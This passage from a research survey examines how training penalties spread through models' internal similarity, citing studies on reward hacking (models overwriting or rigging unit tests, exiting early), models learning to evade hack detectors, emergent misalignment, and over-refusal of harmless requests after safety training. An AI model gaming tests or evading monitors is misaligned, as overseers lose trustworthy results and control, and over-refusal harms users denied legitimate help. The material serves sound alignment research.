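so exiting becomes more common. The first parameter might represent general coding ability, which both hacks use and which the rest of the training data protects. What remains is the direction in which the hacks differ.

The inverse-Hessian formula also assumes that the model has reached a minimum of its training loss. A model that keeps receiving the same penalty never does, because the log-probability of a response has no lower limit. The formula can estimate the effect of a slight penalty on a model that other data keeps near a minimum, but not the effect of repeated penalties. TracIn does not make this assumption, but neither method accounts for how a penalty changes which responses the model samples next.

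### How accurate the estimates are

Gradient products predict the change in loss from a single training step very well. Pruthi and colleagues trained a network with 240,000 parameters on MNIST, compared the estimated and actual changes in loss on 100 test images at each step, and found a correlation of 0.978. They had chosen low learning rates and large batches, which make the estimates more accurate.

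Predicting what one example contributes to the finished model is much harder. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) left one example out of one update, repeated the rest of the training, and measured the change in the final loss on a test example. They calculated the rank correlation between the measured changes and the estimated ones, which is 1 if the two orderings agree and about 0 if they are unrelated. One set of estimates assumed plain gradient descent, as most attribution methods do, while the other accounted for AdamW, the variant of Adam used to train the models.

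| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

How well similarity predicts the spread depends heavily on the optimizer, as the earlier comparison of the ordinary kernel with the sign kernel suggested. Even with the right optimizer, prediction errors grow with the learning rate and the number of steps remaining, because each step adds a small error. These were supervised runs on fixed data. In reinforcement learning, the samples also change during training, which adds another source of error.

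### Attribution in reinforcement learning

In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) deal with the changing samples by estimating influence separately within each round of training. They studied proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that repeatedly collects a batch of experience with the current policy and then updates the policy on it. The data is fixed within a round, so they could apply TracIn to each recorded action.

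In one experiment, an agent learned to slow down when it was close behind another car. Early in training, the records that most raised the probability of slowing down were those in which the agent slowed down and got a positive advantage, or did something else and got a negative one. It made little difference whether the road situation was similar. Later, the most influential records still followed this pattern but came mainly from similar situations. To measure this shift, Hu and colleagues compared the influence scores of records with similar internal vectors. These scores differed widely at first and then became much closer.

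Penalties on alternative actions were among the strongest causes of the target action. In the coding example, a penalty on overwriting could likewise be one of the main reasons exiting becomes more common, especially on exercises that the model represents as similar. But the driving agent chose from a short list of separate actions, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the actions themselves are similar.

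Hu and colleagues tested their scores by retraining a round without the records that had negative estimated influence on the return (the total reward), which consistently improved the agent. When they filtered every round this way, the agents needed 20 to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary training, depending on the task. Deleting all the records with negative scores was often worse than deleting only some of them, probably because the influences of individual records don't add up. The tests show that the scores separate useful from harmful records overall, but not how accurate any one score is. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that the scores lack a clear counterfactual meaning.

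Others have applied the same formulas to language models. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) restates TracIn to describe how one training prompt influences a policy, and *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) starts from the inverse-Hessian formula to value individual sampled responses.

### A similarity score that predicts displacement

Gradients for a large model are expensive to compute and compare, so a measure based on hidden states alone would be more practical. Razin and colleagues derived one from their formula for likelihood displacement by setting all of its mostly positive coefficients to 1. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

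$$\text{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k, \; \sum_{k'} h^-_{k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \sum_k h^+_k \Big\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the hidden states of the preferred response with those of the rejected one, and the second compares the preferred response with itself. A high score predicts that DPO on a pair of responses will lower the probability of the preferred one. A developer can compute the score before any training by running the model once over the data.

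Razin and colleagues scored every pair in two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. From each, they took the 512 pairs with the lowest scores, the 512 with the highest, and 512 around each of the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They then trained a separate copy of each model on each subset and measured how the likelihood of the preferred responses changed. On UltraFeedback, the subsets fell in exactly the predicted order for every model, with higher-scoring subsets producing larger drops in likelihood. In the lowest-scoring subsets, the preferred responses became more likely.

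They repeated the test with two other measures of similarity. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length. The other was the inner product of the two responses' final hidden states. Neither predicted displacement, as the preferred responses became more likely in almost every subset chosen by these measures. This is understandable for the final hidden state. It encodes the whole response, but it comes after the last token, and CHES sums only the hidden states from which the model predicts the response's tokens.

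CHES may succeed partly because of response length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden states of different responses were positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. To see how strong this effect can be, suppose every hidden state has norm 1, any two have an inner product of 0.6, and the preferred response has 10 tokens.

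| Length of rejected response | First term | Second term | CHES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 30 | 64 | −34 |
| 10 tokens | 60 | 64 | −4 |
| 20 tokens | 120 | 64 | +56 |

All the responses in this calculation are equally similar, yet the scores differ widely. In Razin and colleagues' data, high-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response. An overwrite with a full solution followed by a rigged `run_tests()` would also be longer than the honest solution, so the pair would tend to score high, a sign that DPO might make the honest solution less likely.

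For the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues therefore adjusted the score for length. Pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tended to score higher than mixed pairs. Adding a supervised term to the loss, which directly reinforces the preferred responses, prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates more, but this left only about 18 pairs, and training on so little data may reduce refusals less regardless of which pairs are kept. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept.

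CHES predicts what happens to the probability of the preferred response in a pair, but not which other response gains the probability it loses. A developer therefore can't use it to predict whether the early exit will become more common.

### When everything looks similar

The high share of positive inner products suggests that hidden-state similarity may be too uniform across contexts to predict where an update will spread. Tomihari measured high mean cosines, 0.606 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.656 for Qwen2.5-3B, but how much the cosines vary also matters. In Pythia, the standard deviation was 0.085, so a context two standard deviations above the mean has a cosine of 0.776, and one two standard deviations below has 0.436. If the hidden states are equally long, the output-layer effect of a penalty is only 1.8 times as strong in the first context as in the second. The cosines varied more in Qwen,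 with a standard deviation of 0.324, so near-uniform similarity describes Pythia better than Qwen.

Such similar values can hide large differences. Suppose every hidden state in Pythia, scaled to length 1, is the sum of a part that all contexts share and an individual part perpendicular to it. If the average cosine is 0.606, the shared part has a squared length of about 0.606, which leaves 0.394 for the individual part. Two contexts with a cosine of 0.776 then have individual parts with a cosine of $(0.776 - 0.606) / 0.394 \approx 0.43$. For two contexts with a cosine of 0.436, the individual parts have a cosine of about −0.43, so they point in opposing directions even though the raw cosine is positive.

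A similarity search could first subtract the part that the representations share, but a gradient step does not. Its effect in the output layer depends on the raw inner product, so penalizing a token in one context also lowers its logit in the other. The inverse Hessian does correct for the shared part, because directions that all examples share tend to have high curvature and so receive less weight. This correction let Koh and Liang's formula identify harmful 7s even though no two images had a negative inner product.

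### Internal neighbors with little in common on the surface

Some training effects spread much further than the wording of the examples would suggest. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code, incorrect medical advice or episodes of reward hacking can lead it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes evidence that harmless versions of the same datasets don't have this effect. Neither does insecure code if the prompts explain that it is for educational purposes, even though the code is equally insecure.

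One explanation is that the model learned to represent different characters, or personas, during earlier training. Giving bad medical advice and writing insecure code both fit a malicious persona, so training can easily fit the new examples by strengthening the model's internal feature for that persona. The feature then affects answers on other topics too. Researchers have raised and lowered misalignment by adjusting such features while a model runs, which suggests that the features help cause it, but the adjustments did not remove the misalignment completely. A similar effect, called weird generalization, occurs without any malice. For instance, models fine-tuned on facts from a particular century later reason as if they were living in it, even in unrelated conversations.

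Paulo and colleagues used data attribution to find which training examples contribute most to misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to 44 test questions were misaligned. They then ranked the examples by estimated influence, removed a fifth of them, and retrained. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. They also divided the ranked examples into ten equal groups and trained on each separately. The most influential group gave a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth of the data, and the least influential gave one about 20 points lower.

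The visible properties of the advice explained much less. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to be more influential, but selecting examples by these properties had weaker effects than selecting by influence. The examples that mattered also differed between models. Rank correlations of the influence scores between models were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 between training runs of the same model. Two behaviors can therefore have similar representations in one model but not in another.

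Influence may partly reflect how much an example teaches the model in general. After training on only the least influential fifth of the examples, the model gave bad advice in the training domain just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all of them. So some of the difference in broad misalignment could come from weaker learning of the narrow task rather than from a greater distance between that task and the test questions.

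Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tested whether internal vectors alone can replace the gradient comparison. They represented a trait such as "evil" by a direction $v$ in the model's internal activations and asked how training on an example would change the activation along $v$. Without the inverse Hessian, the answer depends on

$$v^\top J(x') \, J(x)^\top \nabla_a L(x)$$

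where $J$ contains the derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters and $\nabla_a L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. The product $J(x') J(x)^\top$ is the same kind of matrix as in the gradient part of the tangent kernel. Replacing it with the identity leaves $v^\top \nabla_a L(x)$, and further simplification gives a plain inner product between $v$ and the activations on the training example. On 1,000 examples, this last method took 57 seconds, while the full version took 1,170.

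Kowal and colleagues used these scores to filter four fine-tuning datasets, each half harmless and half misaligned. The fast methods did better than ordinary influence functions when the training data was close to the test questions, as with misaligned opinions and bad medical advice, but were much less reliable when the data was far from them. On a dataset of faulty solutions to school mathematics problems, the plain inner product sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples, while the gradient-based methods were more reliable.

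The earlier derivation of how a penalty on overwriting could lower the logit of exiting made the same simplification, replacing $J(x') J(x)^\top$ with a positive multiple of the identity. Kowal and colleagues' results suggest that this simplification predicts the spread fairly well for neighboring exercises but poorly for distant inputs, such as a customer's repository in another language. A developer can use the similarity of two hacks' activations to make a reasonable first guess about whether penalizing one will suppress the other, but needs gradients to predict effects far from the training data.

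In all of these experiments, the models learned to imitate examples. The tangent kernel is the same for rewards and penalties, so one small penalty on bad advice should also weaken the persona feature if the kernel links the two. But a penalty also makes competing responses more likely, and its strength doesn't fade as the penalized response becomes rarer. Emergent misalignment is therefore evidence that distant behaviors can be linked inside a model, but not that a long series of penalties would reverse the spread caused by imitation.

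### Kernels that change during training

Similarity measured at the start of training is less useful if training changes it. Ren and Sutherland assume that relative influence is stable, and report checking this on MNIST and on language models. Other experiments showed larger shifts. Pruthi and colleagues used TracIn to search for mislabeled pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They found more mislabeled deer and frogs using gradients from an early checkpoint, and more mislabeled trucks using gradients from a later one. In the driving experiment, similarity between situations hardly affected influence at first but became important later.

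Those networks learned their tasks from scratch, so one would expect their features to change a great deal. Fine-tuning starts from existing features, and Malladi and colleagues' results on classification suggest that the kernel can then stay fairly constant, but only on some tasks. Reinforcement learning on loopholes may be a difficult case because the grader penalizes overwriting and rewards exiting early, so every update that includes both pushes the model to represent them differently. Two hacks that start with similar representations could therefore grow less similar during training.

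The path kernel accounts for any amount of change during training, because it adds up the kernel over the whole run. Nobody can compute it until training is over, so a developer can use it to explain why exiting became more common, but not to predict the increase.

A compromise is to predict only a few steps ahead and then measure again. Deng and colleagues used attribution to select training data, and found that choosing examples by their estimated effect over a short horizon often worked as well as using the whole run, or better. A developer could recompute the overlap between overwriting and exiting every few hundred updates, and check whether a penalty that once suppressed both has begun to suppress one more than the other.

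### Whether the explanation is circular

The claim that penalties spread to similar behaviors is circular if "similar" just means "affected by the same training". For similarity to predict the spread, it has to be measured independently of the spread.

CHES meets this requirement. Its formula is fixed in advance, it uses only the untrained model's hidden states, and it could have failed the percentile test, as the two rival measures did. The tangent kernel before an update also meets the requirement. Paulo and colleagues' scores are a less clear case because they use gradients from the fine-tuned model and its own misaligned answers. A developer would have to produce the problem before predicting it. But scores computed from only half of the test questions worked about as well on the full set, so they captured more than the particular answers used.

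Another way to avoid circularity is to learn the similarities from some training runs and test them on others. *SimHack* does this for the spread of reward hacking between programming exercises. Its simulator doesn't use the model's internals. For each exercise, it fits two pairs of vectors for correct solutions and two for hacks. In each pair, one vector describes how the behavior affects others, and the other describes how it responds to them. The first pair determines how much an update amplifies or dampens the changes training has already made, and the second determines how much new change it adds. How a hack on one exercise affects hacking on another depends on inner products between these vectors, which act as a learned kernel.

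The simulator learned from ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. For eight new training setups of a model with 4 billion parameters, it then predicted the first step at which at least half of the responses would be hacks. The typical error was 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual order was 0.85. Using five real runs of each setup to predict further runs was less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. The patterns of spread seem to carry over from one model size to another, although the test covers the whole simulator, not just its links between exercises. Because the simulator puts all hacks into one category and the grader rewarded them, it can't show how a penalty on one loophole affects another.

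A researcher can also introduce circularity by trying several measures and reporting the one that fits. Attribution methods disagree enough to make this a real risk. In Kowal and colleagues' experiments, scores from two gradient-based methods correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their preferred claim.

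In a fair test on loopholes, the researcher would therefore choose the similarity measure before training. They would then compute the gradient overlaps of the early exit with the overwrite and with the honest solution, and use them to predict whether early exits will become more or less common. Next, they would penalize overwriting for a few updates, with the early exit still undetected, and compare the prediction with the measured change. Repeating this for many pairs of loopholes, including some that look alike to a programmer but have little gradient overlap, would show whether internal similarity predicts more than visible resemblance does.

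## Penalties that also suppress wanted behavior

A penalty that spreads to similar behavior will also suppress some behavior the developer wants. Researchers have measured this effect in more detail than the suppression of undiscovered loopholes, because correct answers are easier to track.

### Correct answers that gain little

Deng and colleagues measured how a single GRPO update changes the log-probability of correct answers. They used two small Qwen models on problems from the MATH dataset and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME problems. They sampled eight responses to each question and kept only questions with both correct and wrong responses. For comparison, they repeated each update with all negative advantages set to zero, so that the wrong responses had no effect.

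GRPO reinforces every correct response in such a group, yet many became only slightly more likely, and in the DeepSeek model a large share became less likely. Without the penalties, the gains in likelihood were much larger, often several times as large for the questions that had gained least. Deng and colleagues call these small or negative gains lazy likelihood displacement, by analogy with the displacement seen in DPO.

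Gains were smallest on questions where the wrong responses were nearly right. One response gave the correct answer in the wrong format. Another reached the correct answer, 770, several times but kept checking its work until it reached the length limit. GRPO penalized the valid reasoning in these responses along with the mistakes.

### Which shared tokens do the harm

To explain the effect, Deng and colleagues treat hidden states as free parameters, as Razin and colleagues did for DPO. They also assume very small steps and responses that all begin with different tokens. Let $p$ be the share of correct responses to a question. Apart from terms that depend on the unembedding vectors, the log-probability of correct response $i$ then grows more slowly the larger this quantity is:

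$$p^- \sum_{k} \sum_{j,k'} \alpha^-_{k,k'} \langle h^+_{i,k}, h^-_{j,k'} \rangle \; - \; p^+ \sum_{k} \sum_{i',k''} \alpha^+_{k,k''} \langle h^+_{i,k}, h^+_{i',k''} \rangle$$

Here $h^+_{i,k}$ is the hidden state at position $k$ of correct response $i$, and $h^-_{j,k'}$ is the hidden state at position $k'$ of wrong response $j$. The weights $p^+ = \sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and $p^- = \sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ are the sizes of the GRPO advantages. The first part of the expression is the effect of the wrong responses, and the second is how much the correct responses reinforce each other.

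Each coefficient $\alpha$ is the inner product $\langle e_a - \pi, \, e_b - \pi' \rangle$ of the model's prediction errors at two positions, where $a$ and $b$ are the tokens at those positions and $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the predicted distributions. The table gives the value of $\alpha$ when the model chooses between two tokens with the same probabilities at both positions.

| Tokens at the two positions | Probability of the token | $\alpha$ |
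|---|---|---|
| Same | 99% | 0.0002 |
| Same | 50% | 0.5 |
| Same | 10% | 1.62 |
| Different | 50% each | −0.5 |

When the hidden states overlap, penalizing a routine phrase that the model was almost certain to write does practically no harm to the correct response, while penalizing an unusual but valid step does much more harm. If similar contexts lead to different tokens, $\alpha$ is negative and penalizing the wrong token helps the correct response.

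Deng and colleagues checked whether the full expression identifies the affected questions. For the DeepSeek model, five of the ten questions with the highest values were also among the ten with the smallest gains. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, six were. The overlap expected by chance is about two. Like CHES, the expression sums terms over tokens, so its success may partly reflect response length.

### What happens without penalties

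Some correct responses in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less likelihood when Deng and colleagues removed the penalties. Negative values of $\alpha$ can explain this, and so can the squeezing effect if the correct response was already likely. The model's average accuracy also dropped by 1.3 points after full training without penalties, but this is weaker evidence because one AIME problem accounts for half of the drop.

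Tang and colleagues found a clearer harm from removing penalties. When they trained Qwen3-8B-Base only by rewarding correct answers, the reward fell sharply and later recovered, but the model had learned to guess answers instead of reasoning step by step. In their tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, weighting penalties twice as heavily as rewards gave the best validation results. The best balance depends on the model, though. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that rewards alone work better than penalties alone in domains where the model lacks basic skill.

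### Weakening the penalty on shared tokens

Deng and colleagues therefore keep the penalties but weaken them on tokens whose score exceeds a threshold. They score each token of a wrong response by summing its $\alpha^-_{k,k'} \langle h^+_{i,k}, h^-_{j,k'} \rangle$ terms over all tokens of all correct responses. In one example, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. A wrong response missed 29 and so counted eight instead of nine. The high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belong to the valid part of the reasoning.

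In the single-update test, removing the penalty on high-scoring tokens increased the gains of correct responses in all three models. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only a little. The table shows average accuracy after full training, in percent.

| Model | GRPO | Weaker penalty on high-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 27.0 | 28.5 |
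| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.9 | 36.3 |

These gains are less certain than the single-update results. For Qwen2.5-3B, the whole improvement comes from one set of competition problems, with no net gain on the other four benchmarks. But the choice of tokens seems to matter, because weakening the penalty on every token of the wrong responses reduced Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy to 40.0%.

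*Token Hidden Reward* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) extended the score to tokens in correct responses. Most tokens scored close to zero, and training only on the few with large scores worked about as well as ordinary GRPO. Training raises the probability of sampled correct responses, and some tokens limit that rise. Giving those tokens more weight left more probability for other answers, and the model solved more problems when it had many attempts. If the task has a loophole, however, those other answers may include an early exit.

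Another option, which *Cliff* also uses, is to leave everything before the first mistake unpenalized. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 wrong responses and found that 88% contained at least one correct step before the first mistake. On average, these openings made up about a third of the response. Liu and colleagues used a separate model to locate the mistake, then rewarded the opening and penalized the rest. Compared with GRPO, this raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 33.7% to 35.4% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 36.6% to 38.0% for Qwen3-8B-Base.

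Liu and colleagues' first version also created a loophole. It rewarded the whole correct opening, so the model learned to split its reasoning into many tiny steps, which put more text before the first mistake. They largely stopped this by leaving the last part of the opening unrewarded.

Other methods find the relevant tokens by changing the information given to the model. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes replaying a response with and without the information that one grader uses, then applying that grader's reward or penalty mainly to the tokens whose predictions change. If only one column name in a database query is wrong, most of the penalty can fall on that name. *Enhancing Multimodal RLVR with Pairwise Token Contrast and Adaptive Trajectory Confidence* (2026) compares the effects of correct and incorrect hints. In a wrong answer about a chart, this put most of the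 penalty on the values the model had read from the chart rather than on its general planning.

### Search agents that collapse

A search agent writes search queries, reads the results, and then answers a question. If the grader scores only the answer, GRPO penalizes a good first search whenever the agent goes wrong later. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, link this to a common failure in which the reward suddenly drops to zero during training.

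While agents were being trained on factual questions, the log-probability of correct responses at first stayed flat as the reward rose. It declined slowly between about steps 60 and 120, then fell sharply as the gradients became very large and training collapsed. Single-update tests at successive stages showed the same accelerating decline. Between steps 120 and 140, one update made the correct responses less likely for more than half of the questions tested.

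Deng and colleagues describe this as a death spiral. As responses lose probability, later penalties push harder and do more damage. Failed responses also came to resemble successful ones. By step 140, about 60% of failed responses began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a successful response. First searches lost probability faster than second searches, and the agent eventually wrote nonsense instead of queries.

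Direct conflict between rewards and penalties can't fully explain this decline. The advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, so a search that appears word for word in all successful responses and 60% of failed ones still gets a net reward. Its probability would fall only if penalties spread to it from other text with similar hidden states, or if something else destabilized training. Other researchers attribute the decline to a mismatch between the systems that generate responses and those that train on them.

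As a remedy, Deng and colleagues added a term to the loss that resists decreases in probability. It applies only to responses with a zero or positive advantage, and only when the total log-probability of a search or answer falls. Ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 steps in all four Qwen2.5 models they tried, while training with the new term remained stable. Average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 35.0% to 48.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 33.6% to 44.1% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The baseline figures come from the best point before collapse, so part of the gain may reflect longer training. The term also resists drops in probability from any cause, so its success does not prove that penalties on good searches caused the collapse.

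### Refusals that spread to harmless requests

Safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless requests that resemble them, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Researchers call this over-refusal.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* explains this side effect with the tangent kernel. In the paper's experiments, Huawei researchers fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. This supervised training contains no negative gradient, but reinforcing refusals acts like a penalty on compliance. The two larger models became safe on more than 90% of harmful prompts, but the models also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that resembled them. For part of its training, the smallest model had about a 10% chance of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

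The researchers estimated the kernel for the first token of the answer, using 25 prompts of each type. Harmful prompts and their lookalikes were strongly linked, and the link stayed fairly stable during training. They measured the link by the overall size of the kernel matrix. Because this size has no sign, it shows that training on one prompt strongly affects the other, but not in which direction. The refusal rates show that the effect was in the same direction, since refusals of both types of prompt rose together.

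They then tried to weaken the link by adding a contrastive training stage before teaching the refusals. This stage used 250 harmless lookalikes and 500 harmful prompts. With all layers after a chosen middle layer frozen, it pulled together that layer's internal vectors for prompts from the same group and pushed apart those for prompts from different groups. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of harmless lookalikes the model answered, averaged over four benchmarks not used in training. The second is the percentage of harmful prompts to which it responded safely.

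| Model | Refusal training only | Lookalikes added to refusal training | Contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77.5 / 72 | 77.5 / 77 | 88.3 / 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0 / 95 | 77.5 / 95 | 88.0 / 94 |
| Llama3-8B | 81.8 / 93 | 81.8 / 91 | 91.5 / 91 |

The researchers reduced the similarity and the spread declined, which is better evidence than a correlation between similarity and refusal. But the contrastive stage also changed other things. Llama3-8B's accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%, and a grading model chose its answers over the ordinary refusal-trained model's only 46% of the time.

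Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested how refusals of harmless prompts decline as those prompts become less similar to the harmful ones used in training. They removed the harmful intent from each harmful prompt and kept the rest, turning a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents into one about retrieving documents legally. They then rewrote these harmless versions to be progressively less similar to the originals. After training on a mixture of harmful and ordinary prompts, a Llama 3 model refused 71% of the most similar versions and 45% of the least similar, compared with 4% and 2% before training.

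Similarly, in the hidden states of a Llama 2 model, harmless queries that the model refused were closer to the sanitized training prompts than queries it answered were. The rewrites also changed the wording and dropped details, so this test doesn't separate internal similarity from surface similarity.

Refusals spread less to harmless requests when Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 general instructions with 248 harmless examples modeled on the harmful prompts. The Llama 3 model's refusals of grade-school mathematics problems, which hardly resemble harmful requests, fell from 96% to 1%. Its refusals of ordinary user queries fell from 57% to 21%, still well above the 5% before safety training. In reinforcement learning, the model refused 18% of harmless requests on one benchmark with the matched examples, instead of 67%.

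### Sparing honest work without sparing the other loophole

A penalty on overwriting can also suppress honest solutions that share steps with the overwrite, through the same kind of overlap that lets it suppress exiting early. In an invented example with two features, one represents ordinary coding steps and the other an attack on the grader. Suppose the gradients of the log-probabilities are $(3, -1)$ for solving honestly, $(3, 2)$ for overwriting and $(1, 2)$ for exiting early. The table gives the changes in log-probability after one step, in units of the learning rate.

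| Training signal | Honest | Overwrite | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalize the whole overwrite | −7 | −13 | −7 |
| Penalize only its attack on the grader | +2 | −4 | −4 |
| Penalize the overwrite and reinforce an honest solution | +3 | −6 | −6 |

Penalizing the whole response suppresses honest work as much as the early exit. Finer-grained credit assignment can avoid this by leaving the coding steps unpenalized, and an honest example can cancel the penalty on those steps. Both methods still suppress the early exit here, because the remaining update acts on a feature that the two hacks share.

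If the penalty applies to too few tokens, it can miss this shared feature. For example, a penalty on only the rigged `run_tests()` may suppress features specific to overwriting, leaving both the early exit and the honest solution unaffected. A token-selection method tuned to protect correct answers would not reveal this, because the tuning doesn't measure how the penalty affects the early exit.

Xue and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary correct programs, used as contrasting examples, would protect honest work less than programs that resemble hacks but define a test function or end a process for a legitimate reason. But such close examples might weaken the suppression of other hacks. In their supervised experiment, replacing the general instructions with matched ones raised the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse from 1.4% to 8.0% on one benchmark.

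## Evidence that a penalty carries over to other loopholes

Several experiments penalized one form of hacking and also measured another. The unpenalized form usually became rarer too, as the tangent-kernel intuition predicts, but representational similarity is only one possible explanation.

### Removing hacks or penalizing them

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in an environment like the one in *SimHack*, where honest solutions and successful overwrites both receive a reward of 3.5. A response counts as a hack only if it passes its own tests and fails the real ones. The researchers call a response an attempted hack if it overwrites the tests but either fails its own tests or solves the problem correctly anyway.

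In their first experiments with this environment, in 2025, the model hacked or attempted to hack in 0.09% of responses before training. After 200 steps of GRPO with no countermeasure, it hacked in 79% of responses to test problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but also overwrote the tests.

The researchers then added a perfect detector, which ran the real tests on every response, and used it in two ways. Screening removed each detected hack from its group, so it contributed nothing to the update. The penalty kept the hack in the group but subtracted 3 from its reward, leaving the 0.5 that an ordinary wrong answer earns. Over three runs of each, hacking stayed near 0% with the penalty but rose to 0.9% with screening. Attempted hacks persisted and increased under screening but not under the penalty, even though screening kept every full hack out of the updates.

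The November 2026 paper repeated the screening experiment with ten runs of 400 steps, and hacking broke out in four of them. In one of those four, most of the responses that remained after screening overwrote the tests, so the earlier figure of 0.9% understated how badly screening can fail.

### Why overwriting grew without any rewarded hacks

Suppose the model writes 16 responses to one problem. Three are honest solutions, one is a correct solution that also overwrites the tests, six are hacks, and six are ordinary wrong answers.

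| Response | Number | Advantage with screening | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 3 | +1.22 | +1.73 |
| Correct solution that overwrites | 1 | +1.22 | +1.73 |
| Hack | 6 | none | −0.58 |
| Ordinary wrong answer | 6 | −0.82 | −0.58 |
| Sum over all responses that overwrite | 7 | +1.22 | −1.73 |

The hacks and the overwriting correct solution all contain a rigged `run_tests()`. If the hidden states just before it are similar, the training updates at that point roughly add together. With screening, only the correct solution's update remains, so training makes overwriting more common, including in responses that turn out to be hacks. With the penalty, the hacks' updates against overwriting are together larger than the correct solution's update in favor of it, so overwriting becomes rarer even where it still earns full reward.

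So a penalty can suppress behavior that the detector never flags and the grader still rewards. But because a hack and an attempted hack use the same loophole and largely the same tokens, the output layer alone can carry suppression between them. Extending the suppression to an early exit, which starts with different tokens, would require the gradient part of the kernel, which the screening experiment doesn't test.

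Wong and colleagues recorded how a detector's scores on the model's activations changed during training, but they did not compare the hidden states or gradients of hacks with those of attempts. The explanation that hacks and attempts share representations is therefore an inference from behavior.

By this calculation, the penalty has no effect when a group contains no correct solution. A penalized hack then earns the same 0.5 as the wrong answers, so its advantage is zero.

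### Detectors that penalize more than hacks

In the 2025 experiments, the researchers also replaced the perfect detector with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. They had trained the probe to flag full hacks but not attempts. When they used it to assign penalties, each run of about 51,000 responses contained at most 3 hacks and 10 attempts.

This looks like suppression spreading from hacks to attempts, but only about 80% of the probe's labels were correct, and nearly all of its errors must have been false alarms because there were hardly any hacks to miss. The researchers suggest that the probe may have detected precursors of hacking. If so, training penalized those precursors directly, and suppression didn't need to spread through the model's parameters to reach them.

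A detector that was more accurate than the probe did worse at preventing hacking. When the researchers randomly flipped 10% of the perfect detector's labels, one of three runs learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15%. The probe's errors might have been useful, but the two detectors also made different kinds of errors. If a detector misses one hack in ten, the average reward for a hack is $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$, which is more than the reward for a wrong answer. False alarms don't raise the reward for hacking in this way. A language model judge also gave some protection when its penalties were applied. It was right only about half the time, but it caught 85 to 95% of hacks.

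The November 2026 paper's results for penalties from realistic detectors are less encouraging, because models often learned to evade the detectors. Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but also led to more evasion.

It also introduced two environments. In one, a model answers medical questions and can earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In the other, it writes short biographies and can raise its score by inventing details. With an improved judge, Wong and colleagues reduced hacking by 23.2 percentage points in the medical environment and by 86.2 points in the biographies, compared with training without a detector. The results show that developers can suppress several kinds of hacking. They don't show that suppressing one kind suppresses another, because each environment had one main loophole and the detectors targeted it.

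### A shortcut feature in the hidden states

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in a similar environment and measured the models' hidden states as they learned to hack. Both learned to replace the tests with harmless print statements.

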